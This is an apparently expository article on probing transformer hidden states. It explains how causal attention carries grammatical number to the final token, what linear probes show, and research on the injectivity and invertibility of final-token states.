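# Probing transformer hidden states, and why the final token's state summarises the text before it

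## Hidden states, causal attention and probes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Internally, it works with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those vectors to find out what can be recovered from them. Suppose a model has processed the words "The keys to the cabinet" and must continue with a verb. The verb should be plural because the subject is "keys", even though the most recent word, "cabinet", is singular. Researchers can train a probe to output "plural" from the vector at "cabinet" alone, because the model has passed the grammatical number of "keys" to that later position.

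*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) used this example to introduce a number prediction task. A network receives the part of a sentence before a present-tense verb and must predict whether the verb is singular or plural. The networks were LSTMs, which process a text word by word and update one running vector. An agreement attractor is a noun like "cabinet" that stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject. Attractors matter because most agreement is easy to predict. On Wikipedia sentences, a network that received only the nouns, in order, still got about 95% of cases right. But the rule "agree with the most recent noun" fails whenever that noun is an attractor. People also sometimes make the verb agree with the attractor, an error that *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity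 Captures Interference* (2023) calls agreement attraction.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, go through the whole process for Pythia-70M, a small model from a family of open models for research. Its vocabulary of 50,304 tokens includes "uphold" but not "upholds", which is split into "up" and "holds". Each token has a position in the text, and in the running example "cabinet" is at position five. A prefix is all the tokens from the start of a text up to and including a given position.

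The model looks up a starting vector for each token, its embedding, which in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers. These vectors then go through a stack of layers, six in Pythia-70M and 24 in the larger Pythia-410M. Every layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms one vector at a time. For position $j$ and layer $\ell$,

$$r_j^{\ell} = r_j^{\ell-1} + O_j^{\ell} + m_j^{\ell}$$

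where $O$ is the output of the attention part and $m$ the output of the MLP. The running vector $r$ is the residual stream at that position, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state there. The hidden state at the last position of a prefix is the final-token state. (Some papers also use "hidden state" for the separate outputs $O$ and $m$. Common software libraries return $r$.) Elhage and colleagues introduced this picture in 2021, and recent work such as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still treats the stream as a shared channel. Each component reads from it and adds its result, so an early layer can affect a much later one directly.

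The MLP processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. Roughly, the model computes a query at each position and compares it with the key at every position it can attend to. The better a key matches, the more content from its position goes into the sum that attention adds to the residual stream.

In GPT-type models, a causal mask limits that reach, so a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. "The" can attend only to itself, "keys" to "The" and itself, and "cabinet" to all five tokens. The models need the mask because they are trained on next-token prediction. At every position of a training text, the model outputs probabilities for the next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Without a mask, the position of "cabinet" could copy "are" from the next position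 instead of predicting it.

The model predicts the next token by comparing the last layer's state at the current position with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Whatever makes "are" more likely than "is" after "cabinet" must therefore be in that one state.

Solinsky and Pakhomov sketch how the subject's number might reach the final token, using the prefix "The man I saw yesterday". The embedding of "man" already marks it as singular. In some later layer, the query at "yesterday" matches the key at "man", attention copies the singular marker across, and the result raises the scores of verbs like "is". *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a direct test in a tiny two-layer model trained on sentences from a template. The model chose the right verb number more than 99% of the time, with up to three attractors in between. Blocking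 the single attention link from subject to verb position in the second layer cut accuracy to about 50%, which is chance, in three of four training runs. In the fourth, part of the information passed through the first layer.

### Models without the mask

BERT and similar models are trained to fill in a blanked-out word in a complete sentence, so they have no causal mask and every position can attend to the whole text. This changes how researchers pose the agreement problem. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) gives BERT the sentence "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", which includes the words after the missing verb. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) explains that a GPT-type model usually gets only the part before the blank.

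The difference matters for probing. When BERT processes "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", its vector at "cabinet" may encode "plural" only because the next word is "are". A causal mask rules out this explanation because later words cannot affect the state at "cabinet". The last token also has no special role in BERT. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found that information about number starts at the subject's position and ends up at the position of the blanked-out verb in the top layers. When they altered only the vector at the blank in layer 12, BERT chose the correct verb form 7.6% of the time.

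The last position in a GPT-type model is a natural place for a probe because it is the only one with access to the entire prefix and because the model predicts the next token from it.

### What a probe is

To probe a model, a researcher freezes its weights, runs it on many texts with known labels, and records each label with the hidden state at a chosen position and layer. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the state, and tests it on texts not used in training. The simplest and most common classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the state's numbers and compares the sum with a threshold. A linear probe that distinguishes singular from plural on Pythia-70M has 512 weights and one threshold, while the model has about 70 million weights.

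Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, ran an experiment almost identical to the opening example on Pythia-410M. They took 29,985 sentences with one to four attractors between subject and verb, recorded the state at the last token before the verb, and trained linear probes to predict the verb's number. They trained on about 24,000 sentences and tested on the other 5,998, with no prefix appearing in both sets. Probe accuracy was 0.93, compared with 0.669 for always giving the more common answer.

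However, a lookup table that uses only the identity of the last token scored 0.847, probably because of the choice of sentences. Every sentence contains an attractor, so a singular noun just before the verb hints that the subject is plural. The table might well answer "plural" for "cabinet" too. Only the improvement from 0.847 to 0.93 is clear evidence that the state contains information from before the last token.

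Probing leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning trains them further to suit a new task. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues also put a classifier on the final state of their main network, but they trained the network and classifier together on labels for grammatical number. It made errors in only 0.83% of cases, while an LSTM that they trained purely as a language model did worse than chance on the harder sentences. The first result shows what such a network can learn when it is trained on the answers. A probe on a frozen model tests what the model has already learned from predicting text.

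Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the method a general form. An original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, after training on an original dataset $D_O$. Its representation of $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$. The probe is a second function,

$$g : f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$$

where $z$ is the property of interest, and it learns from a probing dataset $D_P$ of inputs with labels for $z$. In the running example $f$ is the language model, $x$ the prefix, $\hat{y}$ the next token and $z$ the number of the subject. (For final-token probing one has to specify the position as well as the layer.) The probe's score depends on all four ingredients: $g$, $f$, $D_O$ and $D_P$. An accuracy of 87.8, to take Belinkov's own illustration, is therefore hard to read as a fact about the model until there is something to compare it with. The notation also exposes a gap. The model learned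 to predict $y$ and the probe learned to predict $z$, in separate steps, and nothing in the procedure connects the two.

### From sentence embeddings to decoder-only models

Belinkov traces the approach back to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on the vectors of single words. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues tested whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, words and word order from a vector for the whole sentence. They mostly studied LSTMs that compress a sentence into one vector and then rebuild the sentence from it. Using these vectors, classifiers picked the correct one of eight length ranges 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 20.1% for always picking the most common range. They could also tell which of two words came first in up to 91% of cases.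 Conneau and colleagues later extended the tests to syntax and meaning.

Adi and colleagues also found that classifiers could get word order right 70% of the time from a plain average of word vectors, even though averaging discards the order. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They suggest that the classifiers did better because some words tend to come before others in English. A probe can therefore learn regularities of the language that researchers may mistake for information in the vector.

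*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a study of image classifiers, introduced the word "probe" in this sense. It compares probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without affecting what they measure. It starts from the data processing inequality: if $Y$ depends on $X$, and $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ cannot contain more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. Later layers of a network therefore cannot add information about the image. Yet in ResNet-50, a standard image model, the error of the probes fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last, because the later layers had put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use. A linear probe's accuracy therefore depends on the form of the information as well as its presence.

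The inequality holds for the states at all positions taken together, but a single position can gain information from layer to layer because attention brings it in from other positions. Before the first attention layer, the vector for "cabinet" is the same after "The keys to the" as after "The key to the", so no probe could tell the two apart. If a probe succeeds a few layers up, attention has brought in information about the earlier words.

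Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, brought the method to language models and to subject-verb agreement. They trained "diagnostic classifiers" on the states of an LSTM language model at each word, and counted a result as a success if accuracy on separate test data was significantly above chance. For the upper layer's memory cell, the probe was more accurate when the language model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, with a mean accuracy of 0.91 on those sentences and 0.65 on the others. BERT then became the usual model to probe. More recent studies often use decoder-only (GPT-type) models and read the state at a late token. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, recovers the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a large model's state at the closing full stop.

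### Two questions

An LSTM keeps only its running state, so that state has to hold anything that will matter later. A transformer also keeps the states at earlier positions, so any later position can attend to the state at "keys" again. The causal mask allows the final token's state to draw on the whole prefix, but it doesn't by itself put any information there. We should expect the state just before a verb to contain some record of number, since the next token depends on it. It is less clear why the same state should also contain information about properties that the next token hardly depends on.

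A successful probe shows only that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe of that kind can recover it from the state. Belinkov shows that researchers have often concluded more, for instance that the probe's success explains how the model does its own task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* illustrates the risk with a tiny agreement model. A probe for the subject's number scored 0.99 or above, even on sentences unlike those in training. A probe for the number of attractors did better than guessing on familiar sentences, but on unfamiliar ones its $R^2$ (1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average) fell to −12.3. If the probes had been tested only on familiar sentences, both properties would have counted as decodable. To find out whether the model uses either property, a researcher has to change the state during a run and check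 whether the output changes with it.

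## How attention brings earlier tokens to the last position

A probe can recover "plural" from the state at "cabinet" only because attention has copied the grammatical number of "keys" to that position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the form of attention that GPT-type models still use. Pakniyat (*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, 2026) writes out the steps for GPT-2-small, an older OpenAI model with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Apart from some constant terms, one layer works as follows.

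### One layer at one position

Take position $t$ in layer $\ell$. The layer first rescales the incoming state $r_t^{\ell-1}$ to a standard mean and size, a step called layer normalisation (LN), which gives a vector $x_t$. It does the same at every other position. Each attention head, one of several copying units that work side by side, then multiplies these vectors by three learned matrices:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

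Here $q_t$ is the query at position $t$, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and the value at position $j$. GPT-2-small has 12 heads per layer, and each query, key and value has 64 numbers. The head scores each position by how well its key matches the query:

$$s_{tj} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{tj}, \qquad M_{tj} = \begin{cases} 0 & j \le t \\ -\infty & j > t \end{cases}$$

$M$ is the causal mask and $d_k$ is the dimension of each key. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why the scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the numbers in queries and keys have a variance of about 1, their dot product has a variance of about $d_k$. Without the division, scores could grow so large early in training that one position would get almost all the weight, which makes learning harder.

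A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$a_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{ti}}}$$

Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, later positions get no weight. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} v_j$. The layer joins the outputs of all its heads end to end, multiplies them by another learned matrix to get a vector $O_t^{\ell}$ of the same length as the state, and adds that vector to the residual stream. The MLP comes last:

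$$\tilde r_t = r_t^{\ell-1} + O_t^{\ell}, \qquad r_t^{\ell} = \tilde r_t + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde r_t))$$

In GPT-2-small the MLP expands 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768. It uses the same weights at every position.

In practice the model computes all positions at once. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices, the whole head is

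$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

Row $t$ of the softmax matrix holds the weights that position $t$ gives to each position, and the mask sets every entry right of the diagonal to zero.

### Why later tokens have no effect

Pakniyat proves by induction over layers that the state at position $t$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$. Before the first layer, the state is the embedding of token $t$ plus a vector for its position, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds at every position after layer $\ell-1$. To compute $r_t^{\ell}$, the next layer uses the state at $t$ and the keys and values at positions $j \le t$. Each of those keys and values comes from $r_j^{\ell-1}$, which depends only on tokens 1 to $j$, and therefore on none after $t$. Layer normalisation and the MLP work on one position at a time, so they bring in no information from other positions. The claim therefore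 holds after layer $\ell$, and by induction after every layer.

The proof holds only if the model applies the mask before the softmax. If the model computed the softmax over all positions and only then set the later weights to zero, the later scores would still be in the denominator, so the remaining weights would depend on later tokens.

So the state at "cabinet" is the same whether the text continues with "are", continues with "is" or stops. This helps with probing because a single run over a 1,000-token text yields 1,000 final-token states, one for each prefix. It also means that only the last position can use information from the whole text. The state at "keys" can't include information from "cabinet", however many layers the model has.

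### A head that copies grammatical number

Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is still empty at "cabinet", and one attention head writes the subject's number into it. The head's values are +1 for a plural noun, −1 for a singular noun and 0 for any other word. The query at "cabinet" matches the subject noun best, with a score of 2, and the nearer noun with a score of 1.

| Token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
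|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1.00 | 0.076 | 0 | 0 |
| keys | 2 | 7.39 | 0.564 | +1 | +0.564 |
| to | 0 | 1.00 | 0.076 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.076 | 0 | 0 |
| cabinet | 1 | 2.72 | 0.207 | −1 | −0.207 |

The head writes about +0.36, so the state at "cabinet" encodes "plural" although the word is singular. For "The key to the cabinets", the same scores give −0.36. If both nouns are plural, the result is +0.77, and if both are singular, it is −0.77. A linear probe that uses only this coordinate, with a threshold of zero, would classify all four cases correctly.

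The example also shows how such a head can fail. If the score for "cabinet" rose above 2, the sign would flip and the model would tend to make the verb agree with the wrong noun. A hundred extra words with a score of 0 would not change the sign, but they would shrink the signal to about +0.04. The example assumes that the key vector for "keys" marks it as the subject. The word's embedding can't provide this information, since "keys" is not always a subject, so earlier layers would have to compute it from the context.

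Trained models contain heads much like this one. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, looked for them in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers of eight heads, using pairs like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They measured the model's preference for the right verb as the logarithm of the ratio between the two verbs' probabilities. The preference shrank by 67% when they replaced one fourteenth-layer head's output at the last position with its average over many sentences. When they used the head's output from the other sentence of the pair instead, the preference moved 68% of the way to its value for that sentence. A single direction within the head's 256 numbers accounted for essentially the whole effect, and changing everything except that direction made almost no difference. A head in the last layer carried a weaker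 version of the signal, and the other heads contributed very little.

The real mechanism is less symmetrical than the +1 and −1 in the example. Yao and colleagues identified ten MLP neurons at the subject's position that amplify the number signal before the head copies it. These neurons respond strongly to plural subjects, but about equally weakly to singular subjects and words that are not nouns. This part of the model therefore seems to represent "singular" mostly as the absence of a plural signal.

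Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a similar head in Google's Gemma 2B that also writes subject number along one direction at the last position. A neuron in the same layer's MLP then raises the scores of plural verbs when the signal is positive and of singular verbs when it is negative. Adding or subtracting the direction they had found with English sentences also flipped the verb's number in Spanish sentences. However, this head attends broadly to the context rather than concentrating on the subject noun. By the middle layers, some words between the subject and the verb also carry information about the subject, so the head may get part of its signal from those words.

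### Routes through other positions

Information about "keys" can reach the last state directly, if "cabinet" attends to "keys". It can also go through "to", if "to" attends to "keys" in one layer and "cabinet" attends to "to" in a later one. At each layer, information either stays at its position or moves to a later one. With five tokens and three attention layers, a route from token $i$ to the last state is fixed by where the information is after the first layer and after the second, $k_1$ and $k_2$, with $i \le k_1 \le k_2 \le 5$. The first token has 15 such routes. The last token has one, since its information has nowhere else to go. For $n$ tokens and $L$ layers, the number of routes from token $i$ is

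$$\binom{n-i+L-1}{L-1}$$

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, connect these routes to influence. They ask how much the last state changes when the embedding of token $i$ changes slightly, and derive an upper bound:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial r_n^{L}}{\partial r_i^{0}} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{i \le k_1 \le \dots \le k_{L-1} \le n} \bar a_{n k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar a_{k_2 k_1}\, \bar a_{k_1 i}$$

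Each term in the sum is one route, and $C$ is a constant. Each factor $\bar a$ is a rescaled attention weight, plus 1 if the information stays at the same position, because the residual stream carries it along. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed and layer normalisation as a simple rescaling. Because this is an upper bound, a token with many routes may still have little influence.

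The table shows how much the residual stream matters. It gives each token's share of the last position's state after three layers, first if each layer replaces the state with the output of attention, and then if each layer keeps half of the old state. The calculation assumes that every position attends equally to all the positions it can reach, and it leaves out the MLPs.

| Token | Routes | Share, attention only | Share, half of old state kept |
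|---|---|---|---|
| The | 15 | 67% | 33% |
| keys | 10 | 21% | 20% |
| to | 6 | 8% | 14% |
| the | 3 | 3% | 11% |
| cabinet | 1 | 1% | 22% |

For long texts, *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives an exact formula for the attention-only case. With $H$ layers, the influence of a token a fraction $x$ of the way through the text is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

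With one layer, every token has the same influence. With three, a token 1% of the way in has about 44 times the influence of a token in the middle. Residual connections counteract this bias toward the start, as the last column of the table shows, and the way a model encodes positions can too. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) finds that these effects together often produce a U-shape, with more influence at both ends than in the middle. The paper tested its model of influence, which adapts the share of the old state, against measured influence in 30 combinations of transformer and dataset. The average error was about 85% smaller than with either an attention-only model or one with a fixed share. The table is therefore only a rough guide to real models, whose heads also attend to tokens very unequally.

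Information from distant tokens has to take indirect routes when a model limits how far back each position can attend. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses this kind of limit, called a sliding-window mask. If each position could attend only to itself and the two before it, "cabinet" could not attend to "keys", but the grammatical number of "keys" could still reach it in two layers through "to" or "the". In such a model, the last position can draw on the whole text only if there are enough layers to carry information from the first token to the last.

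### Access is not storage

Attention can carry information from earlier tokens to the last position, though some may be lost on the way. The model doesn't generally need to collect everything there. Unlike a recurrent network, it doesn't depend on one fixed-size vector, because attention gives each step direct access to all previous states, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains. If a text opens with someone's name, the name can stay in the keys and values at its own position until a later position uses it.

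When a model generates text, it keeps these keys and values in memory, in the key-value cache. Later tokens never change earlier states, so the model can compute each key and value once and reuse it. Pakniyat proves that the model makes exactly the same next prediction from the cache and the next token as it would from processing the whole text again. Pakniyat also calls the cache a "minimal sufficient statistic", but the proof doesn't rule out that something smaller would be enough.

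The key-value cache is far larger than the final-token state. In GPT-2-small, each token adds a key and a value of 768 numbers each in every one of the 12 layers, for a total of 18,432 numbers. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model can process, the cache holds almost 19 million numbers, while the final-token state after any one layer has 768.

In these formulas, each layer computes its keys and values from the states after the previous layer, so the states after the last layer produce none. Later positions cannot attend to those states, and the model uses them only to predict the next token. The state at "cabinet" after a middle layer contributes to the prediction at "cabinet", and its keys and values are also available to every later position.

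### BERT's classification token

The original transformer had an encoder, which processed the source sentence without a mask, and a decoder, which used a mask while producing the translation. GPT-type models descend from the decoder and BERT from the encoder. BERT puts a classification token, CLS, in front of every text. CLS can attend to everything that follows, so it can summarise the text even though it comes first. In a GPT-type model, a token in that place would have the same state for every text.

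What CLS collects depends on how the model is trained. BERT is trained to predict from the final state of CLS whether the second of two sentences follows the first in the original text (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024). *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that most of the content of CLS comes from around the boundary between the two sentences, a sensible place to check whether they fit together. After fine-tuning for a task like judging sentiment, CLS becomes a summary of the whole text, according to *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021).

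Although the CLS token has access to the whole text, its final state is not a complete record of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Behrendt and colleagues, who showed that other tokens and intermediate layers contain useful information that the final CLS state leaves out. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) tries to recover some of this information by combining CLS with other tokens and layers. There is no reason to expect the last token of a GPT-type model to be a complete record of the text either.

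### Lifting the mask for the first token

Many GPT-type models put a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) before the text. Under the causal mask, BOS can attend only to itself, so its state contains nothing about the text. Yet later positions often give it a large share of their attention, a pattern known as an attention sink. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) makes use of this attention by setting the first row of the mask to zero in one layer, only while the model processes the prompt. BOS then attends to the entire prompt, and later positions can use the result by attending to BOS. The method needs no retraining or additional tokens.

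To test whether BOS now identifies its prompt, researchers ran two models that process images and text on 500 inputs. They compared each BOS state with the average state of the other tokens in every input, and counted how often the closest average came from the same input. Guessing would succeed 0.2% of the time. The success rate peaked at about 68% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% for Qwen3-VL-8B, then declined in the late layers.

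The method also improved average scores on four text benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.9, against 57.3 for the next-best method, and Gemma-3-12B scored 70.8, against 69.3. The gains were uneven, and on a conversational question-answering test Llama did better with ordinary prompting (51.6 against 48.7). It is unclear why the method helps. Attention to BOS fell by only 2 percentage points in Llama, where the average score rose by 3.6, but by 52 points in Qwen3-VL, where the score rose by 1.4. An earlier method called OutRo also lifted the mask for attention sinks, and its developers reported that this step alone brought only marginal gains on questions about video and sound.

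The change complicates probing because, above the edited layer, every position in the prompt can attend to a BOS state that contains information about later tokens. The induction proof therefore no longer holds and, as in BERT, the state at "cabinet" may encode "plural" because of a later "are". To rule this out, a researcher would have to probe no higher than the edited layer, or end the prompt at "cabinet".

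## How much of the prefix the last state preserves

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prefixes almost never end in the same final-token state, at least in an idealised model that computes with exact real numbers. One might expect many prefixes to share a state, because the state has the same size however long the prefix is, attention averages over positions, and layer normalisation discards a vector's original scale.

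A function is injective if it never maps two different inputs to the same output. According to the theorem, the map from prefixes to final-token states is injective for almost every setting of a model's weights. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" therefore give different vectors at "cabinet", and so do two 1,000-word texts that differ only in their second word. The theorem does not give the size of the difference, which may be extremely small.

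### Why collisions almost never happen

Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last layer's final-token state for the prefix $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$. Two prefixes collide if they have the same final-token state.

The proof starts from the fact that a transformer is a real-analytic function of its weights, meaning that near any setting of the weights, a power series gives the exact value of each number in the state. Polynomials and exponentials are analytic, and so is every component of a GPT-type model whose MLPs use an activation function such as GELU. An analytic function that is zero throughout some region, however small, is zero everywhere. The activation function ReLU outputs 0 for every negative number but not for positive ones, so it is not analytic and the theorem does not cover it.

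Now take two different prefixes, $s$ and $s'$, and consider the squared distance between their states:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

Because $h$ is analytic, the two prefixes collide either for every setting of the weights or only on a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume in the space of weights, just as a line takes up no area on a plane. A single setting that separates the prefixes rules out the first possibility. For "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", one such setting makes a head at "cabinet" attend almost entirely to the second position and copy the token there. If the prefixes differ in length or in their last token, switching off everything except the token and position embeddings is enough.

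There are finitely many prefixes up to a given length, so the collision sets of all pairs together still have measure zero. Training starts from random weights. If these come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, the chance of starting in any of these sets is zero.

Training could still move the weights there. One step of gradient descent changes them to

$$\phi(\theta) = \theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

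with step size $\eta$ and training loss $\mathcal{L}$. If $\phi$ flattened a whole region of weights onto the collision set, many starting points would end up in it. The determinant of $\phi$'s matrix of derivatives gives the factor by which a step expands or shrinks volume near a point. This determinant is analytic too, and it is not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. Elsewhere, a step can stretch or bend a small region but cannot flatten it. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is therefore still zero, whichever training examples the model receives at each step.

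The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length, at least one attention head per layer and step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone can still build a model with collisions by hand. If "key" and "keys" had exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other would not change the state at any layer. Texts that differ only at two positions can also collide if those positions share a position vector and the other weights suppress all other signals of position.

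*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to other smooth training methods, including the common optimiser Adam. At each layer, either some pair of prefixes produces the same state whatever the weights, or almost all weights give every prefix a different state. The first case applies before the first attention layer, where the vector at "cabinet" doesn't depend on "keys". The proof doesn't cover clipping large updates or using low-precision numbers, which real training often does. Computers also store every weight with a limited number of digits, so the theorem needs testing on real models.

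### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and the Pile, a mixed collection of texts. They compared the final-token states of every pair of prompts, roughly 5 billion pairs in all, and counted a pair as a collision if its states were less than $10^{-6}$ apart. They found no collisions in any model or layer. The table gives the smallest distances in four of the models.

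| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances between states grow with depth, but so do the lengths of the vectors. Von Strauss found that in Llama and Qwen models, the distance divided by the average vector length stays roughly constant across layers.

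In a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave about 34 billion pairs per prompt, or 343 billion in total, and again none collided. The tests still covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. The prompts came from ordinary text and code, so the search could easily have missed unusual texts whose states nearly coincide.

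People often quantise a model to save memory, rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. With 4-bit and 8-bit weights, three models still produced no collisions, and the smallest distances between last-layer states were about 1.5 to 5 times as large as at full precision. This comparison is rough because the paper reports two different full-precision minimums for Llama, 0.620 in one test and 1.274 in another. Quantising the weights changes the model slightly but does not round the states it computes.

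### Recovering a text from the states at all positions

If every prefix has its own state, one could in principle recover a prefix by trying every possible text until one gives the right state. For five tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this could take $3 \times 10^{23}$ attempts. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, needs at most about 250,000 because it uses the states at all five positions. Suppose someone has GPT-2's states after a certain layer for "The keys to the cabinet", but not the text itself. SIPIT works from left to right:

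1. The first state depends only on the first token. SIPIT runs the model on one candidate token after another and compares the resulting state with the observed one until it finds a match, "The".
2. It keeps "The" and tries candidates for the second position. Only "The keys" gives the observed second state.
3. It continues in the same way, with the recovered tokens as the prefix, until it has all five.

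SIPIT uses gradients to decide which candidate tokens to try first. It still finds the right token when the observed state is noisy, as long as the error is less than half the smallest distance between the states of any two candidates.

In a test on GPT-2-small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. Ten of the prompts were random sequences. It averaged 28 seconds per prompt, compared with more than an hour when it tried candidates in random order. It also recovered fifty 10-token prompts without error from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

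However, SIPIT's success does not show that any single state preserves the whole prefix, because at each position the algorithm already knows the earlier tokens and only has to identify the current one. Token embeddings would be enough for that, even though the embedding of "cabinet" contains nothing about "keys". The theorem implies that the last state alone also identifies the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the text from that state to future work.

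A later method, from *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), also needs the states at all positions. It adjusts a continuous vector until GPT-2-small produces the observed state from it, then looks for a matching token among the nearest embeddings. On 10-token web texts, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5% with up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Most failures under the smaller limits therefore occurred because the search narrowly missed the right token, not because two tokens had the same state. Common function words caused most of the errors because many other embeddings lie close to theirs. On 100 prompts that both methods attempted, SIPIT made no errors and was 27 to 47 times faster.

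### When a token repeats many times

In 2024, Barbero and colleagues proved a result that seems to suggest the opposite. If the effect of positional information fades with distance, then a text of $n$ tokens and the same text with its last token repeated once more have final-token states that become arbitrarily close as $n$ grows. They call this representational collapse.

A single averaging head is enough to see why. Suppose a text consists of a 0 followed by $k$ ones, and the head attends equally to all tokens. Its output is the average, $k/(k+1)$. With another 1 at the end, the output is $(k+1)/(k+2)$, and the difference is

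$$\frac{k+1}{k+2} - \frac{k}{k+1} = \frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)}$$

The difference never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, but many models compute with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant decimal digits. With 20 ones the average is 0.9524, with 21 it is 0.9545, and bfloat16 rounds both to 0.953125. No later layer can then use this number to tell the two texts apart.

Barbero and colleagues observed the same effect in Gemma 7B when they asked it to count the ones in a sequence. At around 50 digits, adding another 1 changed the last layer's final-token state by an amount close to machine precision, roughly the smallest difference the number format can represent. With random digits, the states stayed apart for longer. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept them well separated.

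Google's Gemini 1.5 made errors that fit this account. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in 0, it began to answer 1 once the row reached about 300 digits. The experiment did not measure Gemini's hidden states, so collapse is only a plausible explanation.

### Over-squashing and attention to the first token

Information from texts without repetition can also get lost through over-squashing, which occurs when a network has to compress too much information into a vector of fixed size. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) traces the problem to recurrent networks and to graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph. Barbero and colleagues study it in transformers with their upper bound on a token's influence, which adds up the token's routes to the last state.

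*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) extends this bound to layers with several heads. Each step of a route counts the attention weights of all the heads together, and every layer can magnify a change by up to a constant factor. The extended bound leaves out layer normalisation and, like the original, treats the attention weights as fixed. In a real model, changing "keys" to "key" also changes how much "cabinet" attends to each position, so the bound is a guide to real models rather than a strict limit.

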